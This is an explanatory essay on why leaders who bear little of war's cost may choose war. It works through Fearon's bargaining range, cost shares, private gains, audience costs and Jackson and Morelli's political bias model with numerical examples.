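# Leaders Who Bear Little of War's Cost and the Bias Toward War

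## Why war is a puzzle and why leaders' interests matter

The bias toward war is the tendency of people who bear little of a war's cost, and keep much of its gains, to choose war when their country as a whole would be better off without it. Eighteenth-century philosophers accused kings of it. Political scientists and economists have since modeled it and looked for it in legislators' votes, casualty records and opinion surveys. The decision-maker is the person or group that decides whether a state fights: a monarch, a president, a junta, a majority in parliament, or possibly an AI system to which people have handed the choice.

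Remotely piloted aircraft let one side kill with little danger to its own people. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) expects conflict to become more frequent to the extent that machines lower the cost of fighting. His expectation rests on a theory of how that cost affects conflict.

### The bargaining range

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, and both sides know this before they start. James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any explanation of war between rational states must therefore show why they did not agree beforehand to the settlement the war would bring. Whatever that settlement is, both sides would have been better off reaching it without the deaths and debts. This holds even when the winner thinks the war was well worth fighting, because it could have made the same gains without those losses. The only exception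 Fearon allows is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

A small example shows how much room the costs of war leave for a deal. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. State 1 would win with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4, and war would cost each side 0.10. State 1 can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 from war, and state 2 can expect 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30. Together they can expect 0.80, so the war would cost them a fifth of the prize's value.

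Now let them divide the prize in peace, with a share x for state 1 and the rest, 1 − x, for state 2. State 1 does better than war with any x above 0.50. State 2 does better than war as long as it keeps more than 0.30, which means any x below 0.70. Every division that gives state 1 between 0.50 and 0.70 therefore suits both of them better than fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Writing p for state 1's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ for the two sides' costs, the range runs

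from p − c₁ to p + c₂,

and its width is c₁ + c₂, here 0.20, exactly the amount that war would destroy.

The states' relative strength determines where the bargaining range lies, and the costs of war determine its width. If state 1 became strong enough to win with probability 0.8, the range would shift to between 0.70 and 0.90. State 1 would get more, but peace would be as available as before. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so the same casualties make c large in a dispute over a barren island and small in a dispute over a capital city.

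Fearon used this result to criticize an argument he found throughout the literature, that a state goes to war because it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose state 1 holds only 0.30 of the prize today and war is worth 0.50 to it. It prefers war to the status quo, and in many accounts that would be enough to explain war. But state 2 could hand over another 0.25 of the prize, leaving state 1 with 0.55 and itself with 0.45, and both states would prefer this to war. Such a concession, made in money, territory or some other form to avoid war, is called a transfer. An explanation of war has to show why no transfer prevented it, and a state's expected gain from fighting does not show that.

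The result needs three assumptions, and Fearon thought none of them especially strong. There must be some true probability that state 1 would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize must be divisible. And each side must value a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compared a leader who fails this last condition to a compulsive gambler, and suggested Hitler as a possible case. If both sides dislike risk, rather than being indifferent to it, a range of mutually acceptable deals exists even when the leaders bear none of war's costs. So a leader's immunity to those costs does not by itself make peace impossible.

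### Three ways to miss a deal

If a deal nearly always exists, something must stop rational states from reaching it. Fearon found three candidates.

One reason bargaining can fail is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In the example, suppose state 2 believes it would win with probability 0.7, while state 1 still puts its own chance at 0.6. State 2 now wants at least 0.60 and state 1 at least 0.50, and no division gives both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each gains by bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff expected even odds if his side attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

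Another is the lack of commitment, meaning that a state cannot bind itself to keep the peace after receiving a transfer. No court enforces treaties between states, and a rising state will be tempted to ask for more once it is stronger. Its declining rival may prefer to fight now, more because it fears the peace it would later have to accept than because it fears a later attack. Large advantages from striking first can also rule out a deal that both sides would keep. If state 1 would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if attacked first, it will keep to a deal only if its share is above 0.65, and state 2 will keep to one only if state 1's share is below 0.55.

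The remaining possible explanation for war is that states are fighting over something they cannot divide. Gartzke illustrates this with the two women who claimed the same baby before King Solomon. Fearon found the explanation logically sound but less convincing than the others, because states can usually add money or some other issue to the bargain. For example, princes used to buy and sell land, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

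In all three explanations, the state acts as one person. State 1 has one estimate of its odds of winning, one set of private information, one incentive to break its word and one cost of war, c₁. Fearon explicitly assumed rational and unitary "billiard ball" states throughout, and he remarked that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject.

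Two parts of his own article fit the assumption poorly. He notes that a government can make a threat believable by staking its standing with its own public on it, but concedes that this lies outside the framework because it supposes a state run by one party on behalf of another. He also attributes the lack of compromise in disputes such as the Spanish succession before the Franco-Prussian war to domestic politics. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns on the throne, but the publics involved would not have accepted it.

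### Leaders who do not pay

Fearon recognized that leaders' interests can differ from their countries'. His article opens by sorting explanations of war into three kinds: those that blame irrational leaders, those in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, and those in which rational leaders weigh the costs and fight anyway. He pursued only the third kind. He added in a footnote that war may be rational for civilian or military leaders who gain its benefits and avoid the suffering it causes the population. He called such mechanisms "very important empirically" but wrote that he would not explore them.

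He left out domestic politics because, he argued, nobody can tell how much it contributes to war without first knowing what would happen between states that had none. That seems right as a matter of method, and it produced a useful concept, the bargaining range. But in his account the range exists mainly because war is costly, and a cost restrains a negotiator only if the negotiator takes it into account. The 0.10 that state 1 loses in the example is made up of particular losses, such as the lives of conscripts, a shelled town and years of higher taxes, and the negotiator may suffer none of them.

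When one party acts for another, economists call the one whose interests are at stake the principal and the one that acts the agent. Shareholders are the principals of a company's manager, and a client is the principal of a lawyer. The agent is useful because it has time or skill that the principal lacks. The arrangement goes wrong when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully watch, reward or punish what the agent does. In decisions about war, the country is the principal and its leader is the agent.

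One way the arrangement can go wrong is moral hazard, a term from insurance. Someone whose policy covers the full price of a stolen bicycle has less reason to lock it. More generally, people take more risk when somebody else bears the consequences. Economists often reserve the term for cases where the agent's conduct is hidden, which fits war only in part. A president cannot hide an invasion for long, but citizens usually cannot see whether a tolerable settlement was on offer beforehand, and they usually cannot make the leader bear the war's losses afterwards.

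*Political Bias and War*, by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, builds a theory of war on this relation. In its model, a leader bargains on the country's behalf, but the leader's interests can differ from the country's. This difference, expressed as a ratio called political bias, can cause a war even when each side knows the other's strength and could pay to avoid fighting. War can therefore occur without any of Fearon's three obstacles. The difference can also make a leader less willing to fight, since a politician who expects to lose office after a defeat may weigh the losses more heavily than the country does.

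### Kant's ruler

The argument that leaders start wars because others bear the burdens is at least two centuries older than these models. Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is a mock treaty that sets out the conditions under which states might permanently stop fighting one another. Its first "definitive article" requires every state to have a republican constitution, meaning one based on the freedom of its members, their common subjection to one body of law, and their equality as citizens. Kant thought such a constitution was right in itself, but he also expected it to favor peace because of who would bear the burdens of war.

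Kant argued that citizens whose consent is required for war will think hard before agreeing to it, because they would be bringing its hardships on themselves. They would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own possessions, repair the devastation as best they could, and then carry a debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off. Where the subjects are not citizens, he wrote, going to war is "the easiest thing in the world". The head of state there is "the owner of the state" rather than a fellow citizen, and he gives up none of his feasts, hunts, summer residences or court festivals by going to war. He can decide on it for trivial reasons, "as a kind of game for amusement", and leave his diplomats to find a justification. Elsewhere in the essay, Kant objects to princes who hire out their troops to fight another state's enemy, because this treats subjects as things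 to use up at will.

In principal-agent terms, Kant's remedy is to make the principal and the agent the same people. His republic works to the extent that the citizens who consent to a war also suffer it, and every hardship he lists falls on them. If they can hire soldiers to fight for them or leave the debt to their grandchildren, their position moves somewhat closer to the king's.

Kant offered no cases, and his reasoning implies more than the pattern researchers have since reported. Jackson and Morelli describe that pattern, the "democratic peace", as the observation that pairs of democracies are much less likely to fight each other than pairs that include a non-democracy. But citizens who dread the costs of war should dread them whoever the enemy is. If the opponent's identity matters so much, something besides citizens' reluctance must affect whether countries fight. An obvious candidate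 is whether the other side's leader is also answerable for the costs.

Kant's argument also leaves Fearon's question unanswered. Kant explained why a king would not mind a war, but not why he would fight one when his neighbour, who does mind, would give up a province to avoid it. A king who merely loses nothing by fighting might accept the province, while one who wants war for its own sake would be harder to satisfy with a concession, and Kant's few sentences do not distinguish between them. The remaining question is how bargaining changes when the person doing it does not feel what the country feels.

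## Bearing little of the cost versus gaining from war itself

Being indifferent to the cost of war and wanting war itself affect the bargaining range differently, although Fearon, like Jackson and Morelli, treats the two together. A leader who feels little of the cost has less reason to settle but still has some, while one who gains from the fighting may have none.

### The cost share

A leader's cost share, written λ (lambda), is the part of the country's war costs that he or she feels, from 1 for all of them down to 0 for none. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, uses it to separate the leader's view of a war from the citizens'. If a country would win with probability p and war costs it c, the war is worth p − c to a citizen and p − λc to the leader, who may keep out of the army or lose less money than ordinary people do. When each leader bargains on his own figure,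 the range runs

from p − λ₁c₁ to p + λ₂c₂.

In the earlier example, the range of divisions that both leaders prefer to war ran from 0.50 to 0.70. If both leaders have a cost share λ of 0.2, each feels a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the range narrows to between 0.58 and 0.62. That is a fifth of its former width, but some range remains for any λ above zero. At exactly zero, only the division of 0.60 remains, and both leaders consider it exactly as good as war. A leader's indifference to his soldiers therefore does not explain a war by itself, because he would still take a deal that saves him even a small cost.

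A narrow range does make the other obstacles to a deal more dangerous. Suppose two rivers cross the disputed territory and the only workable borders run along them, giving state 1 either 0.55 or 0.65. Leaders who bear the full costs can agree on either river. Leaders with a cost share of 0.2 cannot agree on either, because 0.55 is too little for state 1 and 0.65 is too much for state 2.

Something similar happens when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose state 1 would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.55 if state 2 did. If leaders bear the full costs of war, both sides will keep to any deal that gives state 1 between 0.55 and 0.65. If each leader bears only 0.2 of the costs, state 1 needs at least 0.63 to hold back and state 2 will allow it at most 0.57. No deal then keeps both from attacking, even though the weapons are the same.

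### A gain that only war brings

Now return to the range of 0.58 to 0.62 and let leader 1 also get something worth 0.05 to him from fighting, whoever wins. He needs a share of 0.63 to stay at peace, and leader 2 will give up at most 0.62. No deal is left, even though none of Fearon's three obstacles is present. Writing g for a leader's private gain from war, the range closes when

g₁ + g₂ > λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂,

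that is, when the two private gains together exceed the costs that the two leaders feel.

The same gain would not have prevented a deal between leaders who felt the full costs of war, because their range would have run from 0.55 to 0.70. When both leaders feel the full costs, private gains must exceed 0.20 to close the range. When they feel a fifth of the costs, gains just over 0.04 are enough. A low cost share cannot remove the range by itself, but it allows a small amount of vanity or greed to do so.

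A private gain in this sense is one that a settlement cannot supply. A conquered province does not count, because the neighbor could cede it. Plunder counts if the loot goes to the ruler and his generals while a payment under a treaty would go to the treasury. Patronage counts if a war creates commands and supply contracts for the leader's friends that peace would not. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, names military contractors and politicians among the groups that may collect most of a war's benefits. Glory is harder to classify, since a province won by diplomacy also brings some. Only the extra glory of winning it in battle belongs in g.

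In Glaeser's *The Political Economy of Warfare* (2006), a leader's main private gain from war is a better chance of keeping office. Voters know how good the incumbent is at running a war but know nothing about the challenger. The incumbent's skill wins him no votes in peacetime, but once a war has begun, replacing a capable war leader with an unknown one becomes risky. A war that harms the country can therefore still raise his chance of staying in office. Glaeser weighs this gain against the unpleasantness of leading a country at war.

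Suppose, for illustration, that office is worth 1 to the incumbent in peace and 0.8 during a war, and that he has a 40% chance of keeping it if peace lasts. He gains from a war if it raises that chance above 50%. If his chance in peace is already 90%, he cannot gain from any war. A dictator gets more from office, say 5 in peace and 4.8 in war, so he gains if war raises his chance from 40% to 42%. The country's losses affect these calculations only through the votes the leader loses because of them.

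Glaeser's clearest case is Napoleon III, who fought five wars in 22 years. Before the Italian war of 1859, he told his cabinet that it would unite France's drifting parties "under the mantle of glory". Bismarck came to power in Prussia in 1862, when the legislature was refusing the army budget. Within two months of the victory over Austria at Sadowa, it retroactively approved four years of unconstitutional spending. For American wars between 1898 and 1975, Glaeser found no solid evidence that presidents started wars to win elections. Outsiders more often pushed for war, as Republicans did with President McKinley before the war with Spain in 1898. A politician with little chance of office can win support by demanding a war he will probably never have to lead.

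Glaeser chose these cases from general histories to illustrate a model. They support the claim that some rulers reasoned this way, but they cannot show how often rulers do. The gamble sometimes failed, as when Napoleon III lost his throne in the war of 1870.

Glaeser's model also has no bargaining, because the rival only fights back. In the bargaining model, a leader's wish to keep office has to pass the test above to cause war. Davis cites a model by Tarar in which war occurs only when the leader values office enough to eliminate the bargaining range created by the costs of war.

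Davis also asks why the leader's own country does not buy him off. In the example, leader 1 turns down a share of 0.61 because he needs 0.63. His citizens expect only 0.50 from war, so they would gain by paying him something worth 0.02 to accept. Davis proves more generally that if a government can move value between domestic groups at no cost, it always chooses peace when both sides have full information, even if it cares a hundred times more about the people who profit from war than about everyone else. It can take the better deal abroad and compensate those people at home.

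War becomes possible when some of the value of such payments is lost in transfer. Davis calls these losses redistributive frictions, and they include the waste from taxation and the political damage of, say, taxing soldiers to compensate arms manufacturers. Frictions can also make war less likely, because a government that struggles to tax those who profit from war cannot easily share their gains with others.

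Davis's result seems right, and it narrows what counts as a private gain to benefits that neither the enemy nor the leader's own country can replace. In practice, many benefits still qualify. Citizens have no accepted way to pay a president for not invading another country. Staying in office is especially hard to replace, because voters can promise to keep a leader who makes peace and then vote him out.

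### When leaders do not know each other's costs

A leader's low share of war's cost can lead to war even if the leader gains nothing privately from it, provided one side lacks information. Suppose state 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and war follows if state 2 refuses. State 2 knows its own cost of war, c₂, but state 1 knows only that c₂ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and m. For now, leader 2 bears the full cost.

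Let state 1 demand p + d, which is d more than it could expect to win by fighting if war cost nothing. State 2 loses d by accepting and c₂ by fighting, so it refuses when c₂ is below d. The chance of that is d/m. Leader 1 gains d if state 2 accepts and loses λ₁c₁ if it refuses, so the demand is worth

p + d(1 − d/m) − λ₁c₁(d/m)

to him. This is largest when d = (m − λ₁c₁)/2. Dividing by m gives the chance of war:

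½(1 − λ₁c₁/m).

With c₁ = 0.10 and m = 0.20, a leader who feels the full cost demands 0.65 and runs a 25% risk of war. A leader with a cost share of 0.2 demands 0.69 and runs a 45% risk. Neither wants a war, but the second demands more because a refusal would hurt him less. Even a leader who feels none of the cost stops at a 50% risk, since he still prefers an accepted demand to a war. If the leader with a cost share of 0.2 also gains 0.05 privately from war, his risk rises to 57.5%.

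If leader 2 also feels only part of the cost, state 2 refuses more readily, and λ₂m takes the place of m in the formula:

½(1 − λ₁c₁/λ₂m).

The chance of war now depends on the ratio of the two cost shares. If both fall in the same proportion, it does not change, because leader 2 refuses smaller demands than before and leader 1, knowing this, demands less. If only leader 2's cost share falls, the chance of war goes down. At λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 1 it is zero, because leader 1 has so much more to lose that he demands no more than 0.60. In this model, the risk of war rises when the leader making demands bears a smaller share of its cost relative to the leader who can refuse them.

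That conclusion depends on what state 1 does not know, though. Suppose both sides' costs are known to be 0.10, but only state 2 knows how strong the two armies are, and from state 1's point of view its chance of winning could be anything between 0.45 and 0.75. Working through the same steps gives a chance of war of

1 − (λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂)/0.30.

When the uncertainty is about military strength, the probability of war rises from 33% if both leaders feel the full costs to 87% if both have a cost share of 0.2. Equal reductions in the leaders' cost shares cancel out in the first version of the model but not in this one, because uncertainty about strength does not shrink when leaders feel less of the cost. This second version may be the more relevant one, since Fearon's main historical example, Russia and Japan in 1904, concerned military strength.

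### Whether a mediator could guarantee peace

Some of these wars result from the bargaining procedure, a crude take-it-or-leave-it demand. Liu therefore uses mechanism design to ask whether any procedure could guarantee peace. In Liu's model, a powerful mediator hears each leader's private report about his strength or costs and then fixes a division. The real-world example is Robert Gates, the American envoy in the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, who promised to share satellite information on whether each side was keeping its word.

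If the mediator never allows a war, he cannot punish a bluff. Every leader will then report whatever brings the best terms, so the mediator has to give each as much as the toughest possible leader in that leader's position would demand. Peace can be guaranteed only if the prize is large enough to cover both demands.

In the version where state 2's cost is unknown, the toughest leader 2 has no costs and insists on 0.40. Leader 1, with a cost share of 0.2, insists on 0.58. Together they need 0.98 of a prize worth 1, so a mediator who fixed state 1's share at 0.59 would prevent every war that the ultimatum risked. Where strength is unknown, leaders who feel the full costs need 0.50 and 0.45, which together are also less than the whole prize. With cost shares of 0.2 they need 0.58 and 0.53, a total of 1.11, so no mediator can rule out war. Political bias, which in Liu's model is the cost share,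 determines whether peace can be guaranteed.

Liu assumes that citizens must also accept the settlement, and weights each group by its influence. Citizens who bear the full costs would need only 0.95 in total across the two countries. In the example, peace can therefore be guaranteed again if the leaders' weight in each country falls below about 31%.

Liu's condition does not include audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for threatening war and then backing down. Audience costs change what a leader gets from a settlement. His share of the war's costs changes what he gets from war, and that value sets the least he will accept in a settlement. A leader who fights on to stay in office is a third, separate case, since he may feel every loss but expect peace to end his career.

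Liu's result for audience costs assumes that they divide a settlement between leader and citizens, so whatever the leader receives comes out of the same fixed prize. That assumption is open to question, because voters can also reward a leader who makes peace by re-electing him, which need not use up any of the disputed territory.

### Which constraints citizens should choose

Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, start by assuming that citizens lose nothing by re-electing a leader. The leader of state 1 privately learns how likely he is to win a war. He can leave things as they are or start a crisis. If he starts one, state 2 makes an offer, and he either accepts it or goes to war. He bears only a share λ of the war's costs, and he wants to stay in office. The citizens decide in advance how likely they are to keep him after each outcome, but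 they cannot see the terms of a settlement.

Suppose state 1 holds 0.30 of the prize, war costs each side 0.10, the leader bears 0.2 of his country's cost, and he values office as much as the whole prize. The best rule for the citizens makes his chance of keeping office 8 percentage points lower after a war than after a settlement. This offsets the 0.08 of the country's cost that he does not bear, so he weighs war as a citizen would. The rule also makes his chance 20 points lower after a settlement than if he had never started the crisis. State 2 makes generous offers only if it believes that weak opponents don't start crises, and without this penalty a weak leader would start one just to get the offer.

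Under this rule the leader still goes to war whenever his chance of winning is above 0.60, which happens 40% of the time in the model. Citizens accept that risk even though they bear all the costs and fully control their leader, because threatening war gets them better terms. This counts against Kant's expectation that such citizens would be very reluctant to fight. The risk also doesn't depend on λ, because citizens impose a larger penalty for fighting on a more insulated leader.

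When war is costly enough, citizens can do better by rewarding their leader for fighting than by penalizing him for it. Suppose state 1 holds 0.60 and war costs each side 0.20. State 2 would then rather buy off even the strongest opponent than fight, and it has to offer more to a leader who minds war less. The citizens do best if their leader acts as though he felt half the costs. If he really feels only a fifth, they should still penalize fighting. If he feels all of them, they should make him more likely to keep his job after a war than after a settlement, and count on state 2's offer to prevent the war.

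The published version, *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* (2022), keeps the finding that citizens should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, even though they don't value consistency for its own sake. It also shows that when citizens can see the terms of a settlement, they can threaten to dismiss the leader for accepting less than the most state 2 would give. Under the best such rule, war never occurs, whatever share of its cost the leader would bear.

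Real publics show little sign of behaving this way. Snyder and Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them, and domestic audiences cared more about the policy itself than about whether a leader's actions matched his words. Ashworth and Ramsay can partly accommodate this, because the citizens in their model also care only about results, and because a threat of dismissal that works never has to be carried out. The second point also makes the theory hard to test, since the historical record would look the same whether the penalty worked or didn't exist.

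## Jackson and Morelli's model of political bias

If voters rarely make leaders answer for the costs of war, the decision to fight depends heavily on what the leader personally stands to win and lose. Jackson and Morelli express those stakes as a single number, political bias, and work out how large it must be before two states fight even though they could bargain. Both states know each side's odds of winning, the damage war would do and the spoils, and in the main version of the model any treaty they make is binding.

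### When a leader wants war

State 2, the challenger, has wealth w₂, and state 1, its target, has wealth w₁. If they fight, state 2 wins with probability p₂ and state 1 with probability 1 − p₂. The war destroys a fraction C of each state's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's prewar wealth. For example, if both start with 100, C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, the war destroys 10 on each side and 40 passes from the loser to the winner. The winner ends up with 130 and the loser with 50.

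The decision-maker in state 2 holds a share a₂ of its wealth and would get a share s₂ of anything it won. The fighting costs him a₂Cw₂ for certain. Defeat, with probability 1 − p₂, costs him another a₂Gw₂, and victory, with probability p₂, brings him s₂Gw₁. He wants war when his expected gain exceeds his expected loss:

s₂p₂Gw₁ > a₂[C + (1 − p₂)G]w₂.

Political bias, B₂, is the ratio s₂/a₂. Dividing both sides by a₂ gives Jackson and Morelli's condition:

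B₂p₂Gw₁ > [C + (1 − p₂)G]w₂.

A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs a war as the whole country would. A leader who holds a tenth of the wealth but would get three tenths of the spoils has a bias of 3, and in effect counts every gain three times. The bias can also be below 1, for instance if a politician expects to lose office after a defeat.

Because only the ratio matters, a ruler can own most of the country and still be unbiased. Kant's "owner of the state" has a bias of 1 if he owns everything and would own the conquests too. He is biased only if, as Kant assumed, other people bear the losses.

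With equal wealth and even odds, the condition becomes B₂ > 1 + 2C/G, or B₂ > 1.5 in the example. Only the ratio of C to G matters, so a war that is twice as destructive and twice as lucrative tempts the same leaders.

Solving the condition for p₂ gives the lowest chance of victory at which a leader wants to fight:

p₂ > (1 + C/G)/(1 + B₂w₁/w₂).

In the example, an unbiased leader chooses war only if his chance of winning is at least 62.5%. A leader with a bias of 3 needs a chance of only about 31%, so he will choose some wars that he expects to lose.

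Jackson and Morelli's Proposition 1 covers the case where the two sides cannot pay each other. Two unbiased states never both want war, because war destroys part of their joint wealth and they cannot both expect to end up with more. If both leaders are biased enough, both want war. For any given pair of biases, neither leader wants war if it destroys enough relative to the spoils.

### Weak attackers and the limits to empire

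Who wants to attack whom also depends on how wealth affects the odds of winning, which Jackson and Morelli call the technology of war. They analyze three versions of it.

| Odds of winning | State 2 wants war when | Unbiased state 2, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to wealth | (B₂ − 1)Gw₁/(w₁ + w₂) > C | Never wants war |
| Always even | B₂w₁/w₂ > 1 + 2C/G | Wants war if state 1 is more than 1.5 times as rich |
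| Richer side always wins | w₂ > w₁ and B₂Gw₁ > Cw₂ | Wants war if it is richer, but less than 4 times as rich |

With proportional odds, a state that holds a third of the joint wealth wins a third of its wars. Its expected spoils then equal its expected losses of territory and treasure, so the destruction war causes leaves any unbiased leader expecting a net loss from fighting. This version of the model is the most favorable to peace, and several of the model's neatest results depend on it.

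Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, noticed that weak states sometimes refuse to concede, or even start the war, although they expect to lose. Political scientists call this the uneven contenders paradox. In Jackson and Morelli's model, it can happen because the weak state's leader is biased or because the odds of winning depend little on wealth.

Suppose state 1 has wealth of 100 and state 2 has 50, and each state's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, so state 2 has a one-in-three chance. Its leader wants war if his bias is above 1.375, while state 1's leader wants war only if his is above 1.75. If both have a bias of 1.5, only state 2's leader wants war, even though he would probably lose. A state's spoils depend on its opponent's wealth and its losses depend on its own, so the poorer state has more to gain and less to lose.

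If each side always has an even chance of winning, the weak state needs no bias. Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, recall Adam Smith's remark that a wealthy nation is "of all nations the most likely to be attacked". Jackson and Morelli suggest North Korea as a possible modern case. The biased leader of a poor country with access to weapons that could sharply improve its odds against a neighbor may be able to extract payments from others.

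A successful conqueror, however, eventually loses interest in war. As state 2 grows richer than its remaining victims, w₁/w₂ falls towards zero and the chance of victory its leader requires rises towards 1 + C/G, which is greater than 1. Conquest also reduces the leader's bias. If he starts with a tenth of his country's wealth of 100 and takes three tenths of the 40 it wins, he holds 21 out of 130 after the war's costs, or 16%, and his bias falls from 3 to about 1.9. He would then not attack a country less than about a seventh as rich as his own, even if victory were certain.

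Jackson and Morelli present this as a limit to empire that comes from the ruler's own incentives. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every war destroys a fixed fraction of the attacker's wealth, but an empire would not lose a tenth of its wealth by annexing an island. They accept that the cost of fighting a tiny state may be small, but reply that any minimum cost is enough for their conclusion. A minimum cost does protect states with too little wealth to cover it, but the empire could still conquer every richer state. They also note that a very rich state may tempt poorer ones to attack it, and that the largest empires ended after repeated attacks by weaker challengers.

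### When a transfer prevents war

Now suppose that state 1 offers a transfer t and that a treaty binds state 2 to keep the peace afterwards. Jackson and Morelli assume that leader 1 bears his ordinary share a₁ of the payment, while leader 2 gets the same share s₂ of it as he would get of the spoils of war.

Leader 1 will pay up to the amount that war would cost him. That is the destruction, plus the plunder he expects to lose, minus the plunder he might take, weighted by his own bias:

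Cw₁ + p₂Gw₁ − (1 − p₂)GB₁w₂.

Leader 2 has to receive at least

p₂Gw₁ − [C + (1 − p₂)G]w₂/B₂.

A transfer can prevent the war if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, this becomes

C/G ≥ (1 − p₂)(B₁B₂ − 1)/(1 + B₂w₁/w₂).

If both leaders are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero and the condition always holds, so two unbiased states that can make binding deals never fight, whatever their wealth and odds of winning. Jackson and Morelli call this result, their Proposition 3, unbiased peace. They offer it as a new explanation of the democratic peace, to the extent that democratic leaders are less biased than dictators.

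One biased leader is often not enough for war. The right-hand side is also zero or negative whenever the product of the two biases is 1 or less, so a leader with a bias of 3 cannot cause an unavoidable war against one with a bias of 1/3. For war to be unavoidable, the product has to exceed 1 by a margin that grows with the destructiveness of war.

In an example where each country has wealth of 100, the odds of winning are even, C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, a leader wants war only if his bias is above 1.5. If both leaders have a bias of 1, neither wants war and neither pays the other. If leader 1 has a bias of 1 and leader 2 has a bias of 3, leader 2 wants war. Measured in units of his own stake, war is worth 90 − 20 + 60 = 130 to him, while peace without a payment is worth 100. A payment of 10 is worth 30 to him, so that is the least he will accept. Leader 1 expects to have 90 after a war, so he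 will pay at most 10, and a transfer of exactly 10 prevents the war.

When both leaders have a bias of 3, war is worth 130 to each of them. Both are willing to fight and neither will pay to avoid war, although each country expects to end up with 90 instead of 100.

War can also occur when one of the leaders does not want it. If leader 1 has a bias of 1.4 and leader 2 a bias of 2, leader 1 prefers peace but will pay at most 2 for it, while leader 2 insists on 5.

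The product of the biases appears because war can move wealth in either direction, while a transfer moves it only one way. If state 2 loses, its wealth goes to state 1. Leader 1 counts that gain B₁ times, while leader 2 counts the loss once. A payment from state 1 can compensate leader 2 for forgoing plunder, but it cannot compensate leader 1 for doing the same. The factor 1 − p₂ appears for the same reason. If state 2 is certain to win, leader 1 cannot gain any plunder, so some payment will prevent the war however biased the two leaders are.

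Proposition 2 shows that a transfer can prevent war over a wider range of costs if leader 1 is less biased, if state 2 is more likely to win, or if state 1 is richer relative to state 2 while the odds stay the same. A new weapon that improves the challenger's odds can therefore make war easier to prevent with a transfer, though the target pays more. A more biased challenger wants war in more situations, so there are more wars for a payment to prevent, but he also demands a larger payment.

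The result that unbiased leaders avoid war applies to two states. With three, war can also occur without bias. In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) consider three equally strong states, any two of which can easily defeat the third. Whatever division they agree on, at least one state holds a third or more, and the other two do better by joining against it and splitting what it has.

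### When nobody enforces the treaty

The result changes if state 2 can take the money and attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli note that an international organization might enforce the deal, or that state 2 might honor it to protect its reputation, because it expects to collect from other states later. Without enforcement or a concern for reputation, the payment prevents war only if state 2 does not want to attack after receiving it.

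A payment does this partly by making state 1 a poorer target and partly by giving state 2 more to lose. But it also improves state 2's odds. If p₂′ is state 2's chance of winning after a transfer t, the peace holds when

B₂p₂′G(w₁ − t) ≤ [C + (1 − p₂′)G](w₂ + B₂t).

Jackson and Morelli use an example to show that paying more can be worse than paying less. Each state has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C and G are both 0.1, leader 1 is unbiased, and leader 2 has a bias of 4. With a binding treaty, leader 2 would accept 1.25 and leader 1 would pay up to 10. Without one, leader 2 would take the 1.25 and attack. If the odds stayed even, he would need at least 6.25 to prefer peace.

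Now suppose a payment of 8 leaves the odds almost even, but a payment of 10 raises state 2's chance of winning to three quarters. After receiving 8, leader 2 expects gains from war of about 18.4 and losses of about 19.8, so he stays at peace. After receiving 10, he expects gains of 27 and losses of 17.5, so he attacks.

Jackson and Morelli admit that the numbers may look contrived. A payment in money would hardly shift the odds so abruptly, but a payment in territory might, if the last piece contained the fortress that guards the rest. Their historical example of a transfer that failed for lack of commitment is the Munich Agreement of 1938, after which Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia anyway. In their 2009 survey, they add that the agreement would have failed even without Hitler's racial aims. They also describe a possible remedy of paying in installments, timed so that the aggressor always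 prefers to wait for the next one.

Proposition 4 shows that unbiased states stay at peace even if they cannot commit, but only when the odds of winning are proportional to wealth. The proof takes one line, because with those odds an unbiased state never wants war and no transfer is necessary. With other odds, unbiased states can end up fighting. Suppose that state 1 has wealth 10, state 2 has wealth 1, the odds are always even, C = 0.1 and G = 0.2. State 1 will pay at most 1.9 to avoid war, which leaves it with 8.1 and state 2 with 2.9. State 2 still expects to gain 0.81 from war and lose 0.58, so it attacks. With a binding treaty, a transfer of 0.8 would have secured peace.

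The same thing happens when the richer side always wins. If the two states have wealth of 20 and 25, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, the poorer state will hand over as much as 10 to avoid war. The richer state then has 35 and would still profit from war, which would cost it 3.5 and bring it 4.

Beviá and Corchón focus on how much states spend on fighting, a choice that Jackson and Morelli leave out. In Beviá and Corchón's model, each state decides how much of its wealth to commit to the war, and the winner takes everything that is left. The odds of winning are proportional to this effort instead of to wealth, treaties are not binding, and the leaders are unbiased.

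Suppose one state has 90, the other has 10, and neither can recover anything it spends on the war. The poor state spends all 10, and the rich state does best by spending only about 22. The poor state then wins about a third of the time and ends up with about 22 on average, more than twice what it has. It will attack unless the rich state pays it. A payment of 15 leaves them with 75 and 25, and the poor state then no longer gains by attacking. The rich state prefers to pay, since war would leave it with about 47 on average.

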